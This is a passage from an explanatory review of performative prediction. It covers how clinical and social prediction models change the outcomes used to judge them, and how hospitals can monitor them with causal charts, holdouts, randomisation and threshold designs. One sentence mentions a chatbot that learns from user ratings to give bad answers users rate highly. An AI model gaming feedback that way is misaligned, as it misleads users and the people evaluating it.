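Their self-fulfilling case concerns ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on the new records, and the predicted chance of survival for such patients falls to 0%. As long as the hospital keeps its rule, that prediction is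 performatively stable. If ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

In the self-defeating case, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent it, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Suppose the true risk without treatment is 60%, treatment halves it, and staff treat only patients with a predicted risk above 40%. Retraining on the treated patients lowers the prediction to 30%, so staff stop treating similar patients and the observed risk returns to 60%. The next retraining raises the prediction to 60% again. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar jump at a threshold to show that a stable model may not exist. The limited-sensitivity condition fails because a tiny drop in the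 prediction, from just above 40% to just below it, stops treatment and doubles the risk.

Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling depends on what people do with it. A high predicted risk of death could lead one hospital to intensify treatment and another to withdraw it.

When doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient then dies, the prediction may not have changed the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. The prophecy is operative if the patient would have died even with treatment. In both cases the record shows a prediction of death, no treatment and a death, so the hospital can't tell from it whether treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical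 weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients may be unusual, though, in ways that weren't recorded.

### Accurate models that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients without becoming less accurate. Their formal setting is deliberately simple. There is one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or nobody. Afterwards they treat only the patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

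The researchers measure how well the model ranks patients, called discrimination, by the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if outcomes get worse for one group of patients.

Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients unnecessary side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis. They lose the treatment even though they would have benefited from it, because radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

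The paper's example has no figures, but some simple ones show the effect. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Survive six months, before the model | Survive six months, after |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that it worked better in practice than in testing.

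van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens in a whole class of cases. If doctors treat the patients with the best predicted outcomes, and the treatment never makes the outcome worse, the AUC can't fall after deployment. This is true whether the model was good or bad at ranking patients beforehand. Whether deployment helped or harmed patients depends on the earlier policy:

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
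|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row applies to many warning systems. If staff start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would end a useful programme.

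Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of treatment effects and patient risks. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations can't establish how many deployed models have this problem. The table is also hard to apply directly, since real models use many facts about each patient and doctors seldom treated everyone or nobody before deployment. They recommend using the table only to look for past harm from a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation.

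Their other main result is about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. A model that is calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each kind of patient, the treatment policy hasn't changed or the change doesn't affect the outcome. So a model that stays calibrated after deployment has had no effect on outcomes.

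A loss of calibration therefore isn't necessarily a fault. In the readmission example, where nurses' calls cut a group's risk from 40% to 30%, the 10-point gap between prediction and outcome is the benefit of the calls. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive, so the 20-point gap is the harm. The direction of the gap is useful evidence only if nothing else has changed, because sicker patients or a new drug could produce the same gap.

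Retraining removes this evidence. A model retrained on the new radiotherapy records would correctly predict 60% and 20%. It would have good discrimination and perfect calibration, so the next retraining would leave it unchanged, but the patients who needed radiotherapy would still go without it. van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency for centring post-deployment monitoring on predictive performance. They want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead. They think the best evidence of a model's effect comes from a trial that gives access to a randomly chosen group of caregivers.

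### What the basic theory leaves out

The 2020 framework defines a distribution for each model an operator might deploy, but not for deploying no model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework therefore can't define the effect of deployment, and presents a causal method that does. The lender example avoided this problem because its assumed rule also covers a published prediction of 0.

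The framework also assumes that the world reaches its new state before anyone retrains the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a credit model. Suppose the lender's first prediction will eventually raise average defaults from 10 to 15, and defaults move a fifth of the remaining distance each month. After one month they have reached only 11. Someone who checked then would find an error of 1 instead of 5, and would underestimate the model's influence by a factor of five. Later versions of the theory, called stateful, let each month's data depend on both the model and the previous month's data.

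Several models may affect the same people. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, describe universities with separate admissions models and financial firms that predict the same market, where competition can make the dynamics unstable. Suppose average defaults equal 10 plus 0.6 times the sum of two lenders' predictions. If only one lender retrains, its predictions converge because 0.6 is below 1. If both retrain together, the combined factor is 1.2 and their predictions keep rising, even though each lender could correctly find that its own model meets the condition for convergence.

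In practice, operators seldom know the distribution map. They have data only from models they have deployed, and each deployment takes time and may harm people. They can fit a mathematical model of the map, but Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two sources of error, too little data and a formula that can't represent the true response. When the data come from a single deployed model, cases with identical features all receive the same prediction, so the operator can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features without further assumptions. Tests for performativity try to solve this problem, often by deliberately varying the predictions.

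### Statistical inference under performativity

The basic retraining theorem assumes unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining on samples ends close to the stable model if each sample is large enough, but that result doesn't give an operator a confidence interval. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*.

Errors carry over from one retraining to the next. If chance makes the lender's estimate slightly too high this year, publishing it raises next year's defaults, and so next year's estimate. Li and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the error after any number of retrainings follows a normal distribution, and show how to calculate its variance. The formula adds up the variance from every round's sampling error, counting only the share of each error that survives later retrainings. In the lender's case, half of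 each error passes to the next round, so if sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.5 in each round, the published prediction's standard error eventually rises to about 0.58.

That interval is for the point where the current round of retraining should have ended, which may still be some distance from the stable point. To cover the stable point as well, the method widens the interval by the largest distance that could remain. The added width shrinks with every retraining.

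The paper also adapts prediction-powered inference to repeated retraining, choosing a new weight for the machine-made labels in each round. In simulations with 2,000 unlabelled cases per round, the intervals approached their intended 90% coverage as the number of true labels grew, and the chosen weights made them narrower than intervals based on the true labels alone. The simulated influence was weak (ε of about 0.02), and the outcomes followed a simple linear formula.

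To calculate the variance, the operator has to know how strongly the model affects the data. Li and colleagues propose measuring this by deploying slightly different versions at the same time, such as different prices in different local markets. The lender could publish a prediction of 19 defaults per 100 loans in one region and 20 in a similar one. If defaults averaged 19.5 and 20, the influence would be 0.5, and extending the line down to a prediction of 0 would give 10 defaults. But small differences take a lot of data to measure. With 50,000 loans in each region, the margin of error would be about 0.5 defaults per 100 loans, as large as the difference itself. A bigger difference between the two predictions would make the effect easier to measure but would expose one group of borrowers to more risk.

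The method gives intervals for the model's parameters, but not for the harm the model causes. The lender could infer from a narrow interval around 20 that its predictions had nearly settled, but not that defaults had doubled.

### How little anyone has measured

Most evidence for performative prediction consists of proofs and simulations. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used an assumed formula for how applicants would change their features, and they assumed that these changes would not affect repayment. Kehrenberg and colleagues find only a small number of real-world experiments, and know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Collecting such a dataset would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried.

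Effects are easiest to study when only the outcome changes, as with help for pupils at risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a few studies of this kind that use real data, though the data aren't public. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which self-fulfilling judgements about resuscitation affected survival. These studies are good evidence that predictions can change outcomes, but they don't measure how strongly a particular hospital's or lender's model does so. Without an estimate of ε, an operator can't check the theorem's main condition. Even if predictions stop changing after several retrainings, the operator can't tell from this whether outcomes are better or worse than they would have been without the model.

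## Monitoring a model whose users act on its predictions

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of returning within 30 days without a call from a nurse. Nurses call 80 of them, and a call halves the risk. About 24 of those 80 patients and 12 of the other 20 return, so the hospital records a return rate of 36%. A monitor that compares this rate with the predicted 60% would raise an alarm, even though the model's predictions were correct.

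Calls can also hide a real decline in the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gives another group of patients a 20% risk, and the closure of a local clinic then raises their true risk to 40%. Ward staff notice that these patients are struggling and arrange calls for all of them, which brings the return rate back to 20%. The records match the predictions, although the model now underestimates the risk by half. If the hospital trusted the low scores and stopped the calls, returns in this group would double.

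### Choosing what to estimate

Before correcting for the calls, the hospital has to decide which rate it wants to know. Suppose that without the model, doctors would have arranged calls for only 30 of the 100 flagged patients. The example then contains four different return rates:

| Situation | Return rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody receives a call | 60% |
| Everyone receives a call | 30% |
| Usual care, without the model (30 calls) | 51% |
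| Care with the model (80 calls) | 36% |

To check the accuracy of the model's predictions, the hospital needs the return rate without calls, or the rates with and without calls if the model predicts the risk under each option. To find out whether using the model helps patients, it needs the difference between the rate without calls (51%) and the rate with them (36%), which is 15 returns prevented per 100 flagged patients.

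That difference will be small if staff ignore the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes but largely ignored its recommendations. Liu, Raji and colleagues also point out that an organisation without a model would still use some other method, such as fixed priority rules, so the model should be compared with that method.

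If the hospital already knows how well the calls work, it can estimate what the return rate would be without them. A call halves the risk, so the 24 returns among patients who received one imply about 48 without it. Adding the 12 returns among the other patients gives 60 out of 100, as predicted. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses a version of this idea for statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. It estimates when each patient would have fallen ill without the drug, then checks the model against those times in the usual way. The paper warns that the risk if a patient is untreated and the risk if the doctor does nothing require different calculations. The two risks could differ for a patient who already takes a statin, for example.

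This correction is accurate only if the assumed treatment effect is. If calls became less effective and cut the risk by only a quarter, 36 of the 80 patients would return. A hospital that still assumed calls halved the risk would double that number, estimate the risk without calls at 84%, and blame the model for a problem with the calls.

### Three criteria for a causal monitor

Feng and colleagues work through these choices for their readmission model, which predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. They start with two common measures. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who aren't. If clinicians mainly give appointments to high-risk patients, the recorded positive predictive value will be too low and the negative predictive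 value too high.

The researchers compare three criteria for acceptable performance, each of which must hold both with and without an appointment:

- The average predictive values stay above set thresholds.
- The predictive values stay above set thresholds in each of several chosen subgroups.
- The model is not over-confident about any subgroup, meaning that its predicted risk is not more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance.

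A prediction of 80% is over-confident by 15 points if the true risk is 65%, and so is a prediction of 10% if the true risk is 25%. A prediction of 60% for patients with a true risk of 75% isn't over-confident, because it is closer to 50% than the true risk is.

Averages are the easiest to interpret, and hospitals often use them to approve a model, but they can hide a decline in one group of patients. Subgroup values can reveal it, though the hospital needs enough early data to set a threshold for each group and must adjust for the extra statistical tests. The over-confidence criterion is the strictest, and its alarms are the hardest to interpret because the model may have been badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

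### Weighted CUSUM charts

If nurses chose whom to call at random, the hospital could avoid the effect of calls by looking only at patients who didn't receive one, but nurses probably don't choose at random. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients have an 80% risk without a call and the other 50 have a 40% risk, for an average of 60%. Nurses call 45 of the sicker patients and 35 of the others. Among the 20 who receive no call, 4 of the 5 sicker patients and 6 of the other 15 return, a rate of 50% instead of 60%.

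Inverse propensity weighting corrects this. A sicker patient had a 10% chance of getting no call, so each return counts 10 times. The other patients had a 30% chance, so each of their returns counts 3.33 times. The weighted total is 40 + 20 = 60 returns per 100 patients.

Feng and colleagues put these weights into a CUSUM chart. To check the positive predictive value without a call, each flagged patient adds

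*c* − (1/*p* if the patient received no call and returned, otherwise 0).

Here *c* is the lowest acceptable value and *p* is the patient's chance of receiving no call. If *c* is 55%, the 100 patients add 55 and the weighted returns subtract 60, for a total of −5, so the chart doesn't move towards an alarm. An unweighted chart of the 20 patients without calls would rise by 1 (20 × 0.55 − 10), and more groups like this one would eventually cause a false alarm. The full method also tries every possible starting date for the decline and uses the largest sum.

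The over-confidence chart doesn't need weights because it compares each outcome with the prediction for the option the patient actually received. It therefore doesn't require positivity, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of each option. But it provides little information about an option that staff rarely choose.

The assumptions also depend on whether the data come from ordinary care or from patients whom the hospital assigned to an option at random:

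| Criterion | Ordinary care | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity; no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome | Positivity, which the design can ensure |
| Subgroup predictive values | The same, but the hospital can give less weight to groups that nearly always receive one option | Positivity, which the design can ensure |
| Over-confidence | No unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome | None |

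With ordinary records, the hospital also needs a preliminary study for the two weighted charts, because it has to learn how staff respond to the model before it can calculate the weights. It must then watch for changes in how they respond, for example if they lose trust after a run of bad predictions. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, since staff who trust it make fewer exceptions.

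### Detecting simulated declines

Feng and colleagues tested the charts on simulated patients. They set each chart's control limit to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points. At time 500, the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changed. They tried twelve versions of this change. It affected outcomes either with or without an appointment, and raised the risk by either 10% or 20%. Depending on the version, it applied to everyone, to a subgroup that the charts tracked (40% of patients) or to one that they didn't (35%).

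The naive chart, which made no correction for appointments, raised the fastest alarms when the change affected everyone but was among the slowest in some other settings. The recorded positive predictive value had already fallen substantially when the model went into use, so the chart was partly detecting the effect of the appointments, and its speed isn't evidence that it works better. Every setting included a real decline, so the simulation doesn't show how often this chart would raise an alarm about a sound model.

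Among the charts that corrected for appointments, the over-confidence chart was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Its advantage tended to be larger when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients. Which of the other two charts did better depended on how many patients the decline affected and whether the monitor tracked the right subgroup.

Random assignment helped only in some settings. The simulated hospital's random assignment still favoured the recommended option, but less strongly than clinicians did. This gave more patients an appointment, so the charts were quicker to detect changes in outcomes with an appointment and slower to detect changes in outcomes without one. Random assignment made little difference to the over-confidence chart, which had no extreme weights to reduce. The researchers conclude that monitoring over-confidence with ordinary records is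 a reasonable choice for this model, although the hospital may have to recalibrate the model first.

That conclusion depends on the simulated clinicians having no unrecorded reasons for their choices. The charts also correct only for appointments. Feng and colleagues list other ways a readmission model can affect its own data. For example, emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model had scored as high-risk, which would make the prediction look right.

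### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

These corrections are necessary only if the predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The operator assigns each case a yes-or-no prediction by coin toss, waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups with a chi-squared test. A significant difference is evidence that the predictions affect outcomes, because chance alone decided which prediction each case got. Comparing a model's flagged and unflagged patients wouldn't show this, because a good model gives high scores to people who were already at higher risk. An operator can run OPAB before training a model.

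The paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

*N* = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

Here α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after each prediction, and χ² is the critical value of the test, 3.841 for a 5% false alarm rate. *N* is about 98 if the rates are 10% and 20%, but about 1,880 if they are 10% and 12%, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

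*N* is too small for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum for that purpose. They derive the formula by filling in a table with the average expected results and setting its chi-squared statistic equal to the critical value. In practice, the statistic will fall below that value by chance about half the time, so the test will miss about half of real effects of that size. To detect 80% of them, an operator needs roughly twice as many cases, or about 200 per group in the first example and 3,800 in the second.

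With a given number of cases, some effects are too small to detect, and the paper calls this range of effects a "region of indistinguishability". With 1,000 cases per group and an outcome rate of 10% after one prediction, the formula puts any increase smaller than about 2.8 percentage points in this region. A hospital that finds no significant effect therefore can't conclude that its predictions have no effect.

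Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made to study this problem, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The case study shows that the test can find an effect in real data, but it used page position in place of an actual prediction about a person.

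OPAB can also miss effects that cancel out. If a high-risk label leads to helpful treatment for half of the patients and harmful treatment for the other half, the average outcome may not change. Testing each group separately would reveal this only if the operator knew which groups to compare and had enough cases in each.

Random predictions may also affect people differently from a real model's predictions. Chen and Oberst (2025) explain in *Just Trial Once* that trials of medical models usually randomise who gets the model, not what it predicts, because random alerts would undermine users' trust. A nurse who learns that the alerts are random will stop acting on them. The test would then find little effect, even if the nurse would closely follow a model they trusted.

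### Holdouts

A hospital can avoid false predictions by withholding the score from some patients' doctors. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this method mainly for retraining. Patients in the holdout set can still receive any treatment. Their outcomes show the risk under usual care, which is 51% in the readmission example, and the hospital trains the next version of the model on those outcomes.

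A hospital can also monitor the model with a random holdout, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores. The hospital can estimate the effect of using the model by comparing the holdout's return rate with that of similar patients whose doctors do see scores. If the hospital still calculates scores for the holdout, it can also check them against outcomes that the scores didn't influence. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout, because doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

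#### How large should a holdout be?

A larger holdout provides more training data, which makes the next model more accurate for everyone else, but more people go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for *N* people, *n* of whom are in the holdout, as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person scored by a model trained on *n* people. The best holdout size minimizes the total cost.

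Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of calculation gave a best holdout size of 10,271, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. The case numbers are rough because the researchers used synthetic data and their formula leaves treated women with 37% of their original risk, although the trial result they cite is 63%.

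In a simulation, they also compared holdouts with two alternatives. If the hospital never updated the model, costs rose as the population changed. If it retrained on everyone, including patients whose treatment the old scores had influenced, costs rose sharply. With holdouts, costs stayed low apart from a brief rise whenever a new group went without scores.

The best holdout size for retraining may be too small for monitoring. Suppose 2.2% of women develop pre-eclampsia under usual care and 2.0% do when doctors see the score. With a holdout of 10,000, the hospital could measure the first rate only to within about 0.3 percentage points, more than the 0.2-point difference between the two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need to hold out about 47,000 of the 400,000 women.

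#### Contamination

A holdout is useful only if the model doesn't influence it. Doctors who see hundreds of scores may learn which patients the model scores as high-risk and start giving extra care to similar patients in the holdout. In the readmission example, usual care means 30 calls per 100 flagged patients and a return rate of 51%. If doctors who had learned from the model raised that to 60 calls in the holdout, the return rate there would fall to 42%. The model's apparent benefit would shrink from 15 prevented returns to 6, even though it had helped both groups.

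Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about lasting changes in doctors' habits, because these become part of usual care, which the next model should predict. That is reasonable for retraining, but it doesn't help a hospital measure how much good the model has done. They also suggest having each doctor see only patients with scores or only patients without them. A hospital network could do this by withholding scores from whole clinics, which is a form of cluster randomisation. But clinics differ in ways unrelated to the model, so the comparison needs many of them.

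Shared resources can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, making the model look better than it is. If nurses can make only a fixed number of calls and prioritize patients with high scores, patients in the holdout may get fewer calls than they would have without the model.

### The ethics of withholding and randomising predictions

The main objection to a holdout is that doctors should use any information that could help the patient in front of them. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that withholding a useful score may conflict with this duty. They reply that refusing to use holdouts also harms patients, because retraining on outcomes that the scores have improved can make the model underestimate risk across the whole population.

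This reply is stronger for some conditions than for others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that a holdout can't be used if leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. They think holdouts are easier to justify for problems such as tooth decay, where usual care is often good enough and a missed case is rarely dangerous.

Withholding the score from a holdout group is also easier to justify when there is real doubt that it helps, because patients aren't deprived of a proven treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) reports that few published models have been studied for their effect on patients. The holdout can settle whether the score helps, but once it has shown a clear benefit, the hospital can no longer use that doubt to justify withholding the score.

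Asking patients for consent before withholding their scores would respect their choices, but Chislett and colleagues expect that the volunteers would be too few and too unlike other patients. A model trained on them could be less accurate for the groups that volunteered least. Withholding scores from whole clinics lets each doctor use all the information available there, but makes patients' care depend on where they live. A simple random sample gives the best data and spreads the burden evenly, but without consent it takes the choice away from patients. Chislett and colleagues note that UK hospitals don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but think withholding one may ethically require consent.

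Showing doctors random predictions is harder to defend than withholding predictions, because a false low score may lead a doctor to send a sick patient home. A doctor who sees no score knows it is missing and can rely on other evidence. One alternative is to tell doctors about the experiment and randomise only among patients for whom they consider either treatment reasonable. This avoids deception, but the results apply only to those patients.

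### Natural experiments at score thresholds

Many organisations give people extra attention when their score crosses a threshold. People just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but only one group gets the extra attention, so comparing their outcomes shows its effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require random assignment or withholding attention from anyone who would otherwise have received it.

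*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to study Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. Since 2012, the system had estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first, but didn't require it.

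The system ranked pupils well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. But the scores consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. The model may have been badly calibrated, or schools may have helped the pupils it flagged, and the graduation records alone aren't enough to tell which. The ranking was also less accurate than in early tests (an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.86), which could also have happened because schools' help worked.

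The threshold provides separate evidence. The system labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. The researchers compared pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year:

| Change in label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
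| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A high-risk label may therefore have helped a lot, done nothing or done slight harm. A rise of 4.8 points would be important because it is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. It had nearly a decade of data from a whole state, but few pupils were close enough to the cut-off to use.

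The estimate also applies only to pupils near the threshold. It doesn't show whether the system helped those at the greatest risk, who may have needed more than their school could offer. If counsellors had a fixed amount of time, they might have taken some from pupils just outside the high-risk group to help those just inside it. A difference of 4.8 points could then be a 2.4-point gain for one group and a 2.4-point loss for the other, with no overall benefit.

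People who can influence their scores can undermine the comparison. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of patients who exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for follow-up care. The group just above the threshold would then include more patients who were determined to get help, and who might have done better even without the follow-up care. This is less of a concern in Wisconsin, where the state calculated the scores from more than 40 pieces of data about each pupil and school.

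Randomised trials of similar programmes have had mixed results. The Wisconsin study describes one in 73 Midwestern schools, where a year of using an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes measured. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That programme combined predictions with a set form of advice, while Wisconsin let schools decide how to respond to a label.

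A better model might not have helped Wisconsin much. The researchers found that they could identify pupils who needed help about as well from data about schools and districts as from individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions based on whole schools or districts were also "much more actionable". Monitoring only the accuracy of individual scores would not have revealed this alternative.

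### When the model keeps changing

The standard threshold design assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's. Retraining breaks this assumption, because the outcomes of earlier patients affect the scores that later patients get. A 15% score may also lead to treatment in January but not in June, and a new model may give that score to a different kind of patient.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues solve this by calculating the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold. They then use patients with similar sets of scores to estimate the outcome with and without treatment. In one simulation, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients to a heart-disease prevention programme, so it adjusted its threshold after every 100 patients. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, with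 a 95% interval from 19.3 to 28.8. The true figure was 24.7. To use the method, a hospital must keep every old version of its model and be able to run each one on new patients' data.

Chen and Oberst ask how much an old randomised trial can show about a new version of a model. Suppose a trial compared clinics with and without a model that raised alerts for 100 of every 1,000 patients. A new version raises alerts for the same 100 and for 50 others. The trial shows what happens to the other 950 patients, of whom 90 return, but nobody in it saw an alert for the extra 50. Any number of those 50 could return, so the new version's return rate could be anywhere from 9% to 14%. If the new version instead raised fewer alerts, the trial would already contain outcomes for every patient the new version affected.

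This calculation assumes that staff respond to the new alerts as they did to the old ones. But staff may take alerts more seriously when a model is usually right, so Chen and Oberst assume only that if two models give a patient the same output, the more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome. A trial of at least two models can test this by comparing patients for whom both models give the same output. If those patients do worse with the more accurate model, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in the original trial, so that the hospital can judge more of its later updates without another trial.

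## When the AI influences the labels and feedback used to judge it

Trials and holdouts can show how a model changes outcomes, but only if someone records those outcomes correctly. An AI system can affect the record too. A doctor who has seen a model's diagnosis may write the same diagnosis in the notes, and a chatbot that trains on user ratings may learn to give bad answers that users rate highly. A monitor that relies on such notes or ratings is partly comparing the system with itself.

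### Retraining on altered outcomes

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this problem with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. If their model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the doctor gives only palliative care, which relieves suffering without attempting a cure. The patient then dies, and the next version of the model trains on a record that makes the prediction look correct. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the record, because the patient is treated and dies anyway.

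Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors always follow the model, the records look like this:

| | If everyone had full treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Flagged patients who died | 70 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |

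The model has caused 180 deaths, yet a monitor using these records would show it improving on both measures. A new version trained on them learns to predict death for patients like those 180, so it flags more such patients.

In the simulation, Adam and colleagues measured the false positive rate on separate patients whose labels the model had not altered. When doctors fully trusted the model, this rate kept rising as they retrained the model, while the AUC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients, stayed stable. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold for flagging patients to bring the false positive rate back to 20%, but the rate still rose because the data they used to set the threshold included the altered labels.

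Models that aren't retrained can also get worse over time. Guan and colleagues describe research in which models trained on older data performed worse than those trained on recent data, and a British study in which five models of cardiac surgery risk deteriorated between 2012 and 2019. Adam and colleagues found that a model retrained every year did better than one left unchanged since 1997 when labels were accurate, but did worse when the model altered the labels.

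False positives rose most slowly when the model was retrained with the original training data included in each update. Retraining on only the past year's data was one of the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system. False positives also rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

The most effective remedy was to retrain without any of the new cases that the deployed model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels, which a real hospital couldn't identify. But it removes most of the new evidence about high-risk patients. To detect the problem, the researchers suggest testing for a jump in the model's recorded sensitivity, such as the rise from 70% to 89% in the example. A real improvement could produce the same jump, so the hospital would still have to investigate.

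Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. In the example, deaths nearly triple, which any hospital would notice. But labels that depend on judgement, such as diagnosis codes, could change in the same way without any extra deaths to reveal the problem.

### When successful treatment lowers the score

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study scores that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a high estimated risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination, which reduces infections. If a model trained on the new data replaces the original, it may make vaccination appear unnecessary. They call this kind of replacement "naive updating".

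Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of readmission without help, and each point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower the rate by half a point. The model's first score is 60%, so the recorded rate falls to 30%. The hospital retrains the model on that rate, the score drops to 30%, patients get less help and the rate rises to 45%. Further retraining brings the score to 40%, which correctly predicts the rate after the help it triggers. But a doctor who reads it as the risk without help will underestimate that risk by 20 points.

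Liley and colleagues prove that when people respond strongly enough to the score, successive scores tend to alternate between two values, as in the sepsis example. Even when the scores settle, they generally don't lead to the best use of the available help. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse observed performance, so an organisation might reject a good update.

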